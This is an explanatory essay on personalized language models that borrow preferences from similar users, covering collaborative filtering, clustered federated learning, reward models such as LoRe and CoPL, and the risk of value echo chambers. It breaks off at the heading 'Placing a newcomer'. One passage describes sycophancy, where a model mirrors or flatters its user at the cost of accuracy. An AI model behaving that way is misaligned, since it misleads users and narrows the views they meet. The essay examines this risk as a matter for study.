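# Learning from similar users: personalized AI models and the risk of value echo chambers

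## What does it mean for an assistant to learn from similar users?

A personalized language model's answers depend on who is asking as well as on what they ask. To personalize its answers, the model needs information about each user, but most users supply very little. Developers of recommender systems, the software that suggests films, products or news, faced the same shortage decades ago. They usually dealt with it by predicting what one person would like partly from the records of people who had liked the same things. Researchers now apply this idea to language models through similarity-based pooling, which means estimating what one user wants partly from the data of users whom the system judges similar.

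Suppose a woman has rated eight answers in her first week with an assistant. She marked up the short ones, marked down two that opened with a disclaimer, and preferred a blunt reply about a quarrel at work to a diplomatic one. Then she asks whether to move her father, who has begun to fall at night, into a care home. None of her ratings concern what children owe their parents. But the system also has records of several hundred people who rated those answers much as she did, and when they asked about aging relatives, most of them preferred advice that put the adult child's own life first. So the assistant gives her that kind of advice. She may well find it good, but she never expressed the view behind it and has no way of knowing that it came from strangers.

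### Where the answer comes from

The assistant could have drawn on her own history, on similar users, or on everyone. Her own history is the most faithful source and by far the thinnest. Data from everyone are plentiful and yield the shared baseline, the behavior that all users get when the system applies no personalization, but the baseline ignores whatever sets her apart. Similar users are a compromise: there are many of them, and they resemble her more than the average user does, provided that the system has judged the resemblance well. ("Everyone" is a generous word here. As Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, pointed out, developers at the time typically aligned their models with the feedback of fewer than a hundred paid raters.)

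Eight ratings is very little data. Most of the preference-learning projects that Kirk and colleagues reviewed used fewer than 50,000 data points. That is a small dataset in machine learning, but one person could never provide that many. A new user has provided none, which recommender researchers call the cold start problem.

The assistant could ask her more questions, but this tends to fail. *Collaborative filtering to capture AI user's preferences as norms* (Serramia, Criado and Luck, 2023) explains that people tire of questions and accept whatever the default is. It cites research on cookie banners, which users ignored 70% of the time and clicked for privacy reasons only 10% of the time. The paper proposes treating each user's preferences as a profile with gaps and filling them in from the most similar users. It argues that the system would not need to know anyone's moral outlook, since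 similar users "might have similar morality" and their preferences would implicitly reflect it. That is what happened in the care-home case. The paper also suggests that the assistant should ask the user directly in sensitive contexts, which surely include a question about a failing parent.

Any method that learns from similar users assumes that people with similar interaction histories will have similar preferences. *CoPL* (2025), a pooling method for language models, states this assumption explicitly. Whether a preference for blunt prose predicts someone's view of filial duty is an empirical question, and the answer could easily be no.

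### Preference data, reward models and user embeddings

Preference data are records of people's choices between answers. In the standard setup, a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The woman's thumbs-up and thumbs-down are a cruder form of preference data.

A reward model is a model trained on such choices that scores how much people would prefer a given response. In the most common form, the gap between two scores fixes the predicted chance that a person picks answer A over answer B:

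P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises an answer's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted choices fit the recorded ones, and developers then tune the language model toward answers that score well. If 60 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B, the best-fitting gap is about 0.4 points in A's favor. A model tuned to that score will lean toward A for all 100 people, including the 40 who prefer B, which is the basic argument for personalization.

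A personalized reward model takes a user embedding as a second input. The embedding is a list of numbers that represents a user's preferences, so that similar users lie close together. The individual numbers seldom have a clear meaning, but the distance between users matters. With eight ratings, the system can place the woman only roughly, and its predictions for her depend on what it has learned from the users nearby. Some systems also group users into clusters, treating the users in each cluster as alike and sharing a model or parameters among them.

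Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) give a formula for a personalized language model in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*. An ordinary language model computes the probability of the next word given the words so far, p(w_t | w_<t). A personalized one also takes into account information about the user, U_i, and computes p(w_t | w_<t, U_i). The formula doesn't specify whether that information came from user i or from similar users, and the user usually can't tell from the model's answer either.

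### Two things that look like pooling

The assistant could have reached the same advice in other ways. If the woman had written that she was tired of relatives who expected her to sacrifice herself, the assistant could have simply agreed. This is mirroring, a form of sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the cost of accuracy or balance. The assistant could also have assumed that people of her nationality think this way, which is stereotyping from a group label. Deleting every other user's ratings would end pooling but not mirroring. It wouldn't end stereotyping either, because a model can learn associations with a nationality from ordinary text.

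The distinction matters because most of the evidence concerns models mirroring individual users. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes sycophancy as the best-documented side effect of personalization. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), a study of how people and models shift each other's opinions in conversation, is also referring to mirroring when it warns of echo chambers around individual users. Evidence of mirroring does not show that a group's norms are reaching its members through the model.

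Pooling is harder to separate from stereotyping. Kirk and colleagues discuss the use of similar users under the heading of profiling, and they have a point, because a system that finds "similar" people by age and postcode is both pooling and stereotyping.

### What there is to correct

The worry about pooling is that it keeps out correction, meaning evidence, arguments or experience from outside a group that could lead a member to revise a belief or value on reflection. The form this problem takes depends on what the model has borrowed from the group.

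Learning tastes from similar users carries little risk. If the woman likes short answers, data from other people who like short answers is unlikely to hurt her. If the system guesses wrong about what she likes, she can correct it by complaining. The closest thing to correcting the taste itself is new experience. She might come to love unfamiliar music, for example, if someone played it to her.

Factual beliefs can be checked against evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Sedatives make old people more likely to fall, even if users who rate answers as she does believe that a sleeping pill would keep her father safe at night and approve of answers that say so. Even someone with no expertise can often see the result of such a check. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives the example of a driver who knows nothing about engines but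 can tell whether the car starts after a mechanic has worked on it.

There is no such test for what she owes her father. Nguyen thinks morality is probably a "cognitive island", a domain where people need good judgment themselves to recognize it in others, because outsiders have no test they can use and no neighboring field supplies one. Correction then has to come through other people. Wark (2024), in *Echo Chambers and Moral Progress*, argues that moral reasoning improves judgments only when people reason with those they take seriously but disagree with, since people who agree with us share our biases and let weak arguments pass. The "only" may be too strong, because people also change their minds after seeing a photograph or a friend's example. Wark allows for both but trusts them less than argument. Still, the thesis supplies a workable standard. On a question of value, a personalized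 model leaves room for correction if its user still encounters serious reasons from the other side.

Researchers already study models that adapt to values. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) fits models to individual users' value priorities, and finds that they align more readily with prosocial values than with self-enhancing ones. Kirk and colleagues distinguish this value personalization from preference personalization, which covers matters like length and formality. A pooled system can mix the two. The woman's ratings were about style, but they matched her with neighbors who influenced an answer about duty.

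### Bubbles and echo chambers

The popular name for the danger is the filter bubble. Eli Pariser, in *Cause for Concern*, an extract from his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, uses the term for the personal universe of information that online filters build around each of us. His idea included pooling from the start, since the filters extrapolate from what a person has done or from "the things people like you like". He thought the bubble differed from a partisan newspaper because each person is alone in it, cannot see it and did not choose to enter it. With pooling, however, the woman shares her bubble with several hundred other users, though she cannot see them or argue with them.

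A language model also does more than a feed, which selects among articles that other people wrote. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favors personalization but warns that the filter-bubble effect could be stronger in language models because they take over analysis and synthesis as well as discovery.

People often use "filter bubble" and "echo chamber" as synonyms, but *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (Nguyen, 2018) distinguishes echo chambers from epistemic bubbles, which include Pariser's technology-produced filter bubbles. An epistemic bubble is a network that leaves out relevant voices, often by accident. For example, someone whose friends are all reliable professors of aesthetics will hear about the New York art scene but may miss the country's slide into fascism. An echo chamber is a community whose members have come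 to distrust outsiders. They hear contrary views but discount them in advance, and if a trusted insider predicted an objection, hearing it increases their trust in the insider. Exposure to the missing voices can therefore break an epistemic bubble, but it either has no effect on an echo chamber or strengthens it.

Pooling by itself could produce a bubble. If the users most similar to the woman never favored answers that dwell on what an old man loses when he leaves his home, the assistant will tend not to give her one. Pooling could not create an echo chamber in Nguyen's sense by itself, because omitting a view gives nobody a reason to distrust the people who hold it, but it could pass on an existing one. If the members of a cluster already prefer answers that dismiss doctors or newspapers, a reward model fitted to their choices will score such answers highly, and a newcomer placed in the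 cluster because of her taste in prose will get them too.

Even if pooling data from similar users creates nothing worse than an epistemic bubble, the bubble may be hard to correct. Wark regards such bubbles as a minor obstacle to moral progress, since one only has to bring in the absent views. But a person who takes most of her questions to one assistant would probably rely on that assistant to supply them, even though it left them out. She also has little reason to look for them. Nguyen observes that agreement normally justifies more confidence, but that it should count for much less among people one picked because they agreed, as when a believer in the Paleo diet chooses trusted peers for their belief in it. A pooled model picks the people for its user and does not show her who they are, so she cannot give their agreement less weight.

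Pooling data from similar users can go wrong on questions of value even when nobody acts with malice or distrusts outsiders. In what Nguyen calls a runaway echo chamber, people choose their moral advisers by their own moral judgment, with no independent check, so any flaw in that judgment reappears in the advice. Pooling would automate the choice of advisers. A value echo chamber is therefore a state in which a system keeps returning a group's own norms to its members and weakens the outside signals that could lead them to revise those norms.

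### From the worry to a testable chain

Kirk and colleagues described this worry for language models in 2023, when ChatGPT did not yet adapt to individual users, in a paper that also proposes limits on personalization. They start from a known flaw in recommender data. People rate only what the system shows them, so early preferences reinforce themselves. They expect this to make a person behave more and more like her past self (homogenization within users) and more like other people whom the model treats as similar (homogenization across users). Pooling would cause the second kind. They also expect a drift toward the technology's defaults, which would affect even people with a personalized model.

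They argued by analogy with recommender systems, measured nothing, and described much of the paper as informed speculation. Their 2024 version keeps the concern that an individual's taste will narrow but drops the passage about similar users becoming more alike. The specific fear about pooling has therefore received less attention than the general fear about personalization.

For that fear to come true, four things have to happen in turn. The system must group people in a way that tracks their values or beliefs, and not just preferences such as answer length. It must then give the groups answers that differ in substance. Those answers must move people toward their group's norm, or keep them there when they would otherwise have changed their minds. Finally, those people's choices must feed back into the data, so that the next model fits the group more tightly. Without this feedback, the answers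 could still do harm, but the harm would not compound.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes such a loop between language models and their users in general. It notes that most models still optimize for all users together, and personalizing them would only break one collective echo chamber into many small ones, each around a single user. Pooling would produce intermediate chambers, each the size of a cluster. In the care-home case, the loop closes when the woman marks the advice as helpful. Her ninth rating joins the records the system uses for the next newcomer who likes short, blunt replies.

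## How are similar users grouped, and when does borrowing from them help?

A system that learns from similar users needs a rule for deciding who is similar, and that rule determines whose opinions a newcomer borrows. The system matched the woman in the care-home example with other users based on eight ratings of style. A different rule could have matched her with people who are her age, ask about the same subjects, or share her views about family, and each group might have favored different advice. Researchers in recommender systems and distributed learning have developed several such rules since the 1990s, and they can say fairly precisely when borrowing reduces error.

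### Predicting from neighbors

Collaborative filtering predicts one person's ratings from other people's. Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues (1994), in *GroupLens*, applied it to netnews, the internet discussion groups of the time, to help people find articles they would like. In the user-based version, the system gives every other user a weight for how closely that person's past ratings track hers, usually a correlation over the items both have rated. It then predicts her rating of a new item with a formula that Breese, Heckerman and Kadie (1998), in *Empirical Analysis of Predictive Algorithms for Collaborative Filtering*, stated in general form:

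predicted rating = her mean + κ × Σ weight_i × (rating_i − mean_i)

The sum runs over the other users i. Subtracting each person's mean corrects for people who rate everything generously, and κ scales the weights so that their absolute values add up to one.

Suppose the woman's average rating is 3 out of 5, and three other users have rated an answer about care homes. The first has a weight of 0.9 and rated the answer one point above his average. The second has a weight of 0.6 and gave it exactly her average, so her rating adds nothing to the sum. The third has a weight of −0.5, because his ratings tend to run opposite to the woman's, and he rated the answer two points below his average. The sum is 0.9 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 + (−0.5) × (−2) = 1.9. The absolute weights add up to 2, so κ is 0.5 and the predicted rating is 3 + 0.5 × 1.9 = 3.95. More than half of the increase comes from the man who disliked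 the answer, because the formula uses his low rating as information about her taste, whatever his reasons for it.

Similarity weights based on few ratings are unreliable. If two people's ratings are unrelated and roughly bell-shaped, they will still show a correlation above 0.5 on eight shared items about one time in ten by chance. At that rate, a service with 100,000 users would find the woman about 10,000 false neighbors. The item-based variant, which *A Comprehensive Review on Non-Neural Networks Collaborative Filtering Recommendation Systems* (2021) also covers, avoids comparing people and predicts from her own ratings of similar items. It still borrows from other users, because two items count as similar when the same people like both.

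Matrix factorization replaces the search for neighbors with user embeddings. Koren and Bell class it as a latent factor model, which places users and items in the same space, on dimensions inferred from the ratings. Each film gets a list of numbers, and each user gets a list of the same length, which is the user's embedding. To predict a rating, the system multiplies the matching numbers, adds up the products, and adjusts for generous raters and popular films. Suppose one dimension happens to track quirkiness and another depth of character. If a film scores 2 and −1 on them, and a user's numbers are 1.5 and 0.5, the film gets 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 points before those adjustments. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, reported that the method had beaten nearest-neighbor techniques in the Netflix Prize, a public contest in predicting film ratings.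 The system still pools users' ratings, though this is harder to see without a list of neighbors. Everyone's ratings shape the films' numbers, and two users with similar numbers get similar predictions even if they have never rated the same film.

### Finding clusters without seeing the data

Both techniques normally require someone to hold everyone's ratings in one place. Federated learning keeps the data on users' devices instead. *Clustered Federated Learning* (Sattler, Müller and Samek, 2019) describes the standard routine. Each device downloads the current model, trains it on its own data, and uploads only the change in the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The server averages the changes, giving more weight to devices with more data, and the next round begins.

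The result is one model for everybody, which cannot fit everyone if users disagree. Sattler and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whom a user will find attractive. If half the users like people in glasses and the other half don't, no single model can be right for both. Clustered federated learning assumes that users fall into groups that can each share one model. The server has to find those groups without looking at anyone's data, so it needs an indirect measure of similarity. *Proximity-based Self-Federated Learning* (Domini, Aguzzi and colleagues, 2024) lists three: how well each cluster's model predicts a user's data, the direction in which training on a user's data changes the model, and the parameters of the user's own model.

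Ghosh, Yin and colleagues (2020), in *An Efficient Framework for Clustered Federated Learning*, use the first of these measures. Their Iterative Federated Clustering Algorithm (IFCA) starts with k different models and repeats four steps:

1. The server sends all k models to a sample of devices.
2. Each device tests every model on its own data and picks the one with the lowest loss, meaning the smallest prediction error.
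3. The device trains that model further on its own data and returns it, together with the number of the cluster it picked.
4. The server averages the returned models within each cluster.

Groups form without anyone assigning devices to them. If a model happens to suit one kind of user slightly better, more of those users end up using it, and their training makes it suit them even better.

Ghosh and colleagues tested IFCA on 4,800 simulated devices, each with 50 images of handwritten digits. They rotated each device's images by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, which created four groups of devices. IFCA reached 94.2% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for one shared model and 63.3% for devices that learned alone. With 200 images per device, accuracy rose to 80.1% for devices that learned alone but only to 95.3% for IFCA, so borrowing helped users more when they had less data.

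Real users rarely differ as cleanly as upright and upside-down digits, and the theory behind IFCA shows why this matters. For a simple linear model, leaving out constants, the final error is at most about

(σ / p) × √(d / (m × n)) + e^(−c × n)

where σ is the noise in the data, p is the smallest cluster's share of users, d is the number of parameters, m is the number of users and n is the amount of data each one contributes per round. The first term shrinks as users join. The second comes from users who pick the wrong cluster, and it shrinks only as each user supplies more data, at a rate c that grows with the distance between the clusters relative to the noise. A million new users with eight ratings each would not reduce it. The guarantee also requires each starting model to lie close to its cluster's true one, within a quarter of the smallest distance between clusters. In practice, Ghosh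 and colleagues found a few random restarts to be enough. Researchers still build on the algorithm: *Communication-Efficient Clustered Federated Learning in Non-IID Wireless Networks* (2026) runs the same loop after first grouping the devices by a matrix of similarities.

Sattler and colleagues start with all users in one group and split it if their needs conflict. They first train one shared model until it stops improving. At that point the changes users send back average out to zero, either because the model suits every user and each sends back almost no change, or because groups of users send back changes that offset each other. In the second case, the server compares the changes by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. With two groups and ample data, users in the same group have a similarity of 1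 and users in different groups have a similarity of −1. The server splits the users in two so that the highest similarity between users on opposite sides is as low as possible, trains a model for each side, and repeats the procedure until no group contains a conflict.

In one experiment, 20 simulated users in four groups held photographs of ten kinds of object, and each group's labels were scrambled differently. A single model shared by all the users stalled at about 20% accuracy. After the method had split the users three times, accuracy was close to 60%. To separate the groups correctly, the method needed about 20 examples per user on handwritten digits, but around 500 on photographs.

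This approach distinguishes users who disagree, such as two people who would want opposite advice about the same frail father, from users who merely have different data. When one user held only the digits 0 to 4 and another only 5 to 9, a single model could satisfy both, and the test for conflict correctly indicated no need to split them. Similarly, splitting someone who asks an assistant only about cooking from someone who asks only about tax law would deprive each of useful data with no benefit. The method also saves the model from every stage in a tree, with the shared model at the root, so a user can move back up to a more general model if the specialized one does worse.

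Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2020), in *Three Approaches for Personalization with Applications to Federated Learning*, independently developed nearly the same loop as IFCA and called it hypothesis-based clustering. They group users by loss because a general measure of similarity may group them by the wrong feature. If a developer wants separate face-recognition models for men and women, for example, a method that compares whole photographs might sort people by whether they took their pictures indoors or outdoors. Measuring how well each model performs the task ties the clusters to the task. But the clusters still depend on what the data measures, so ratings of style produce clusters of people who agree about style.

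On handwritten characters from 2,500 people, grouping users into two clusters instead of training one shared model raised accuracy from 84.3% to 89.1%. The difference nearly disappeared once each user's device trained its model further on the user's own examples, which brought the shared model to 90.0% and the clustered one to 90.2%. For 900 people whose data was not used in the original training, the shared model was slightly more accurate, at 90.3% compared with 90.1%. These users had enough examples of their own to make up for a poor starting point, but a new user of an assistant does not.

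Mansour and colleagues also state the trade-off in general form. A model trained on one user's m₁ examples has an error above the best possible of roughly √(d / m₁), where d measures the model's complexity. That is hopeless for a phone keyboard, where a user supplies hundreds of examples and d is in the millions. Training on all m examples from all users gives roughly

√(d / m) + discrepancy

where the discrepancy is the largest gap, over all models under consideration, between a model's loss on this user's data and its loss on everyone's. More users reduce the first term and leave the second alone. Dividing users into more clusters makes the discrepancy smaller but also leaves less data for each cluster, so the best number of clusters lies somewhere between one for everybody and one for each person.

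### Mixing by degrees

A cluster treats its members as equally alike and everyone outside it as irrelevant. Newer methods often give each user a personal blend instead. Kirilenko, Fenoglio and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference*, present one called FedCRF, in which the share of user j's model in user i's blend is proportional to

affinity(i, j)^(1/T) × reliability(j)

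The affinity measures how similar the two users' updates or predictions are, and the reliability estimates whether j's contribution deserves trust at all. The parameter T sets how selective the blend is. If two neighbors have affinities of 0.9 and 0.3, the closer one counts three times as much when T is 1 and nine times as much when T is 0.5. A second parameter, s, takes the place of the affinity term for the user's own model. At the default of 10, her own model counts as much as ten equally reliable neighbors with a perfect affinity of 1. (Other methods penalize a personal model for straying from a global one.)

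In the paper's tests, borrowing sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. The table gives accuracy for 20 simulated users who form no clear groups.

| How users differ | One shared model | Own data only | IFCA, two clusters | FedCRF blend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They hold different kinds of object | 14.2% | 93.4% | 20.8% | 90.6% |
| The same kind of object looks different | 55.4% | 74.9% | 68.9% | 84.8% |
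| They label the same images differently | 52.5% | 39.5% | 53.0% | 53.5% |
| They have different handwriting | 74.0% | 56.9% | 74.3% | 69.4% |

When users held different kinds of object, each could do well alone, and other people's data mostly hurt. Handwriting was similar enough across writers that the shared model beat the personal blend. Blending clearly helped only when the same kind of object looked different from user to user. The test most like a conflict of values had users label the same images differently. There the blend barely improved on the shared model, and the best result, 58.4%, came from training the shared model further on each user's own data. Each user's labels were scrambled in a different way, so their neighbors' labels were of little use.

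Across six such tests, raising the self-weight from 1 to 10 increased the blend's average validation accuracy from 77.3% to 83.8%, so users did better when they borrowed less. The exception was again the photographs that users labeled differently, where a low self-weight did slightly better.

Real groups are also harder to find than the early experiments suggested. Kirilenko and colleagues ran IFCA on skin-lesion images and supplied the number of medical centers they came from. The clusters matched the centers no better than chance, and accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 68.3% for the single shared model. Operators usually don't know the true number of groups, and Domini and colleagues warn that using the wrong number can lower accuracy considerably.

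### The arithmetic of borrowing

A small calculation with invented numbers shows what a user gains and risks from being in a group. She has rated four blunt answers on a ten-point scale, with an average of 6. Each rating varies randomly around her true liking for blunt answers, with a variance of 9 (the average squared distance from the mean). Across the population, true liking averages 5, with a variance of 4. The system has placed her in a group whose members' true liking averages 7, with a variance of 1.

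With noise of this kind, the best estimate is a weighted average of her own mean and the mean of the people she is pooled with. This is shrinkage: the system pulls a noisy individual estimate toward a group or population average, more strongly the less data there is. The weight on her own ratings is

V / (V + 9/n)

where V is the variance among the people in the pool and n is the number of ratings she has given. The more alike those people are, the smaller V is and the less her own ratings count.

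| What the system uses | Weight on her own ratings | Estimate | Expected squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Her ratings alone | 1 | 6.00 | 2.25 |
| Her ratings and the population | 0.64 | 5.64 | 1.44 |
| Her ratings and the group | 0.31 | 6.69 | 0.69 |

Pooling with the group removes more than two-thirds of the error, but 69% of the estimate of what she likes then comes from other people. If she had 36 ratings instead of four, the expected error would be 0.25 with her own data alone, 0.24 after pooling with the population and 0.20 after pooling with the group, so pooling would help little.

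Liu, Hui and Peng (2022), in *Group Personalized Federated Learning*, found the same pattern in real text. They trained small language models to predict the next word in transcripts of social-media videos, first on everyone's videos, then on a category's, and finally on each uploader's own. In the "general" category, where uploaders had fewer than two videos each, training on the group's videos lowered perplexity (lower is better) from 211 to 178, while training on an uploader's own videos lowered it only to 190. In advertising, where uploaders had almost four videos each, training on the uploader's own videos did better, reaching 125 compared with 158 for the group's. Using both was best in six of the seven categories and practically tied for best in the seventh. But although adding the group stage to personal training improved the average for general uploaders, it helped only about 70%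 of them, and the rest did no better or did worse.

All this assumes that the group's mean is right. Now suppose that it is wrong by an amount b: the system believes that people like her average 7, but their true mean is 7 − b or 7 + b. Since 69% of her estimate comes from that number, the mistake moves her estimate by 0.69b and adds (0.69b)² to her expected squared error. Once b exceeds about 1.25 points, the group estimate is worse than the population estimate. Beyond 1.8 points, she would be better off if the system ignored everyone else. (The 1.44 for the population is an average over all users. The population estimate does better than that for groups near the overall mean, so the threshold for them is lower.)

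Adding members shrinks the random error in the group's mean, but not b. The random error is already small. If 100 members give four ratings each, it contributes a variance of only about 0.03. With 10,000 members, the system would estimate the group's mean to within a few hundredths of a point, but that mean would still be off by b. Adding members also doesn't shrink Mansour and colleagues' discrepancy or the second term in IFCA's error bound. Liu and colleagues assume in their derivation that all members of a group have the same true value. Under that assumption, b is zero and sharing more data always reduces uncertainty.

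### Users near a boundary

The simplest way to get a large b is to put a user in the wrong group. In the example, the population's variance is 4 and the variance within a group is 1, which leaves a variance of 3 between the groups' means. The means of two randomly chosen groups therefore typically differ by about 2.4 points. A user placed in a random wrong group has an expected error of about 3.6, compared with 2.25 without pooling. If the system misplaces more than about a quarter of its users, pooling everyone with the whole population would work better.

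With four ratings per person, the share of misplaced users can easily reach a quarter. If a second group is as large as the first and its members average 5, a system that sorts people by their four ratings alone will misplace about 29% of each group. The user in the example, whose ratings average 6, is exactly on the boundary. Her estimated liking is 6.69 if the system puts her in the first group and 5.31 if it puts her in the second. One more rating could move her from one group to the other, even though her tastes haven't changed.

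Soft clustering avoids the jump. *An Improved Algorithm for Clustered Federated Learning* (2022) mentions a version of IFCA that lets the data on a device belong to several clusters, each with some probability. If the user is equally likely to belong to either group, her estimate becomes 6.00 and her expected squared error is 1.17, compared with 1.65 if the system treats one group as certain. In the 2026 tests by Kirilenko and colleagues on users who did form groups, this soft version recovered the true groups better than IFCA on average and was about three percentage points more accurate.

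More data would settle the matter, but it may take a lot. Galante, Neglia and Leonardi (2024), in *Scalable Decentralized Algorithms for Online Personalized Mean Estimation*, study a simplified version of the problem in which each agent estimates its own average and borrows from agents whose averages look the same. An agent starts by pooling with all its contacts. It computes confidence intervals around its own average and each contact's, and drops a contact once their intervals no longer overlap. The method guarantees a correct separation when each interval's half-width is less than a quarter of the gap between the true averages. With the noise in the example, a gap of two points and 90% confidence, their formula gives about 440 ratings per person. This bound is cautious, and a rougher sorting needs far fewer ratings, but few people will ever rate hundreds of answers on one subject.

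This scheme drops contacts permanently, which makes sense when the averages are fixed, as the paper assumes. But people's values can change, and a person who later came to agree with a dropped contact would get no help from that contact's data.

Members of small groups face a related problem. The first term in IFCA's error bound grows as the smallest cluster's share of users falls. A system that allows only a few clusters will merge a minority into whichever large group's model predicts their ratings with the least error. Everyone in that minority is then a boundary user, even if their own ratings are clear and consistent.

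### Errors that a whole group shares

Placing a user in the right group does not help if the members' data share an error. Some shared errors come from the grouping itself. People who share the woman's taste for short, blunt replies may agree on filial duty no more than people chosen at random. Suppose their views on duty have the population's mean and its variance of 4, but the system assumes a variance of 1 because that is their variance on style. It will draw 69% of its estimate from them, and the expected error will be 2.13, nearly as bad as using her ratings alone. The population estimate, which gives other people's views less weight, would have an expected error of 1.44. A system can avoid this mistake by measuring agreement separately for each subject, if people have rated enough answers on that subject.

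Another source is uneven participation. Standard federated averaging weights users by how much data they supply, and Mansour and colleagues note that this can harm those who supply little. The group's view of care homes may be the view of the few members who often rate such answers, and who may have a grievance.

Members can also be wrong together because they have learned from the same places. If each person's error has a variance of v, and any two people's errors have a correlation of r, the error in the average of N people has a variance of

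r × v + (1 − r) × v / N

When v is 1 and r is 0.3, averaging over ten people reduces the variance to 0.37, and averaging over a thousand reduces it to just over 0.30. Adding more people barely reduces it further. Selecting people for their similarity is likely to raise r, because similar people often read the same things and trust the same advisers. For example, the users who believe that a sleeping pill would keep an old man safe at night probably did not all reach that belief independently.

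The hardest error to detect is in the ratings themselves. The calculation compared each estimate with what the user truly likes. On a question of value, the right standard may be what she would endorse after reflection, and a quick thumbs-up is weak evidence of that. If people tend to approve of advice that relieves their guilt, a group's ratings can predict its members' ratings perfectly and still fail to predict what they would endorse after reflection. Giving more weight to the user's own ratings would not fix this, because they contain the same error.

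Some methods discount members whose data look wrong. One version of FedCRF judges a user's reliability mainly by how well her update agrees with the median update. A user of typical size and distance from the median starts with a reliability of 0.73 if her update points the same way as the median and 0.05 if it points the opposite way. This helped when Kirilenko and colleagues added heavy noise to the training images of 30% of users: this version reached 80.8% accuracy, compared with 77.5% for ordinary averaging. But the formula would give the same low score to a member who disagreed with the group because she had noticed its mistake.

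In another version, the server scores each user by whether her update improves predictions on a small set of test examples it holds. This version did better still, at 82.7%. A user who disagrees with the others but is right can pass such a test on a factual question, such as the risk from sleeping pills, but nobody could write one for the question of what a daughter owes her father.

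## How do personalized language models borrow preferences from similar users?

A film recommender works with a fixed catalogue of films that collect ratings over the years. An assistant writes a new answer almost every time, so usually no other user has rated the answer it is about to give. To borrow preferences from similar users, it needs a reward model that can predict how much a particular person would like an unfamiliar answer.

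Most personalized models keep the Bradley-Terry formula, which predicts a choice between two answers from the gap between their scores, but they give each user u separate scores, score_u. No user rates enough answers to train a whole scoring model alone, so the methods make only a small part of the model specific to each user and learn the rest from other people. They differ in how small that part is and in how they learn the rest.

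### Codes, prototypes and mixtures

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compares its method with two from 2024. One of these, variational preference learning (VPL; Poddar and colleagues, 2024), uses one network to convert a user's choices into a hidden code, which serves as her user embedding, and a second network to score any answer using that code. Both networks learn from all users. Training also adds noise to the codes, which pushes the second network to give sensible scores even for codes that no training user had. When a new user makes eight choices, the first network gives her a code near those of people who chose similarly, so what the system learned from those people shapes how it scores answers for her.

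Pluralistic alignment (PAL), which Chen and colleagues proposed the same year, represents each user's preferences as a weighted average of a small number of prototypes. The prototypes are points in a space where similar texts lie close together, and their weighted average is the user's ideal point. An answer scores higher the closer it is to that point.

LoRe learns a few reward functions that all users share and gives each user a mixture of them:

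score_u(answer) = w₁ × r₁(answer) + … + w_B × r_B(answer)

The weights are never negative and add up to one. Suppose there are two common functions, one rewarding bluntness and the other thoroughness (in practice, the functions have no labels). A blunt answer scores 2 and −1 on them, and a thorough one scores 0 and 1.5. A user with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gives the blunt answer 1.1 points and the thorough one 0.45, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that she will choose the blunt one 66% of the time. With the weights reversed, the chance falls to 24%. For a new user, the system keeps the functions fixed and fits only the weights. In this example it fits a single number, because the first weight determines the second, so it can learn a lot from a handful of choices.

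LoRe adapts matrix factorization to text. A film service can store a list of numbers for every film, but there are too many possible answers to do the same for each, so LoRe computes an answer's numbers from its wording.

Another approach is to share some of the reward model's parameters. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) adjusts the parameters separately for each user, building each adjustment from one matrix shared by all users and one specific to that user. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that the result is close to the best possible, apart from a bias term that depends on how much users' preferences differ. This term resembles the discrepancy in Mansour and colleagues' error bound. On a dataset of people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, the method predicted 74.65% of choices correctly, compared with 73.25% for the best earlier method.

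### CoPL's graph of users and answers

Unlike these methods, *CoPL* looks up particular neighbors, and it is designed for very sparse data. In one test, each user chooses between two answers in eight pairs from a survey of 25,993. If the pairs are assigned at random, two users have about a 0.25% chance of sharing one. Among 10,000 users, each therefore has roughly 25 others who saw one of the same pairs, and almost never anyone who saw two. It would be impossible to compute a correlation between two people's ratings, as GroupLens does.

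CoPL gets around this by following longer connections. It builds a graph with a node for every user and every answer. Each choice adds two links, a positive edge from the user to the answer she picked and a negative edge to the one she rejected. Every node starts with a random embedding of 512 numbers, and the system then updates the embeddings in four rounds of what computer scientists call message passing. Each round has three steps:

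1. Each user node adds up the embeddings of the answers she picked and, with a different set of learned weights, those of the answers she rejected.
2. Each answer node does the same with the users who picked it and the users who rejected it.
3. Every node combines these sums with its own embedding to get a new one.

The more edges a node has, the less weight each edge carries. After two rounds, a user's embedding contains information from the about 25 people who saw one of her pairs. After four, it also contains information from roughly 500 more people who share a pair with those 25. Two users' embeddings can therefore end up close together even if the users have seen none of the same answers.

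The system predicts which answer a user will choose by multiplying the user's embedding by each answer's embedding, as in matrix factorization, and comparing the results. Training adjusts the starting embeddings and the weights until the predictions fit the recorded choices.

The graph can score only answers that are in the survey. For new answers, CoPL trains a language model, a version of Google's Gemma with 2 or 7 billion parameters, to read the text and produce a score. It keeps the model's original parameters fixed and adds adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters. One adapter serves all users. There are eight more to select from, and a small gating network reads the user's embedding and switches on one of them at each layer of the model:

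parameters for u = original + shared adapter + w × selected adapter

Here w is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how clearly the gate favors that adapter. The embedding affects the scores in no other way. If the gate picks the same adapters for two users at every layer, their models differ only in how strongly the adapters count. In effect, the users form a cluster, even though nobody specified the clusters in advance.

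### Placing a newcomer

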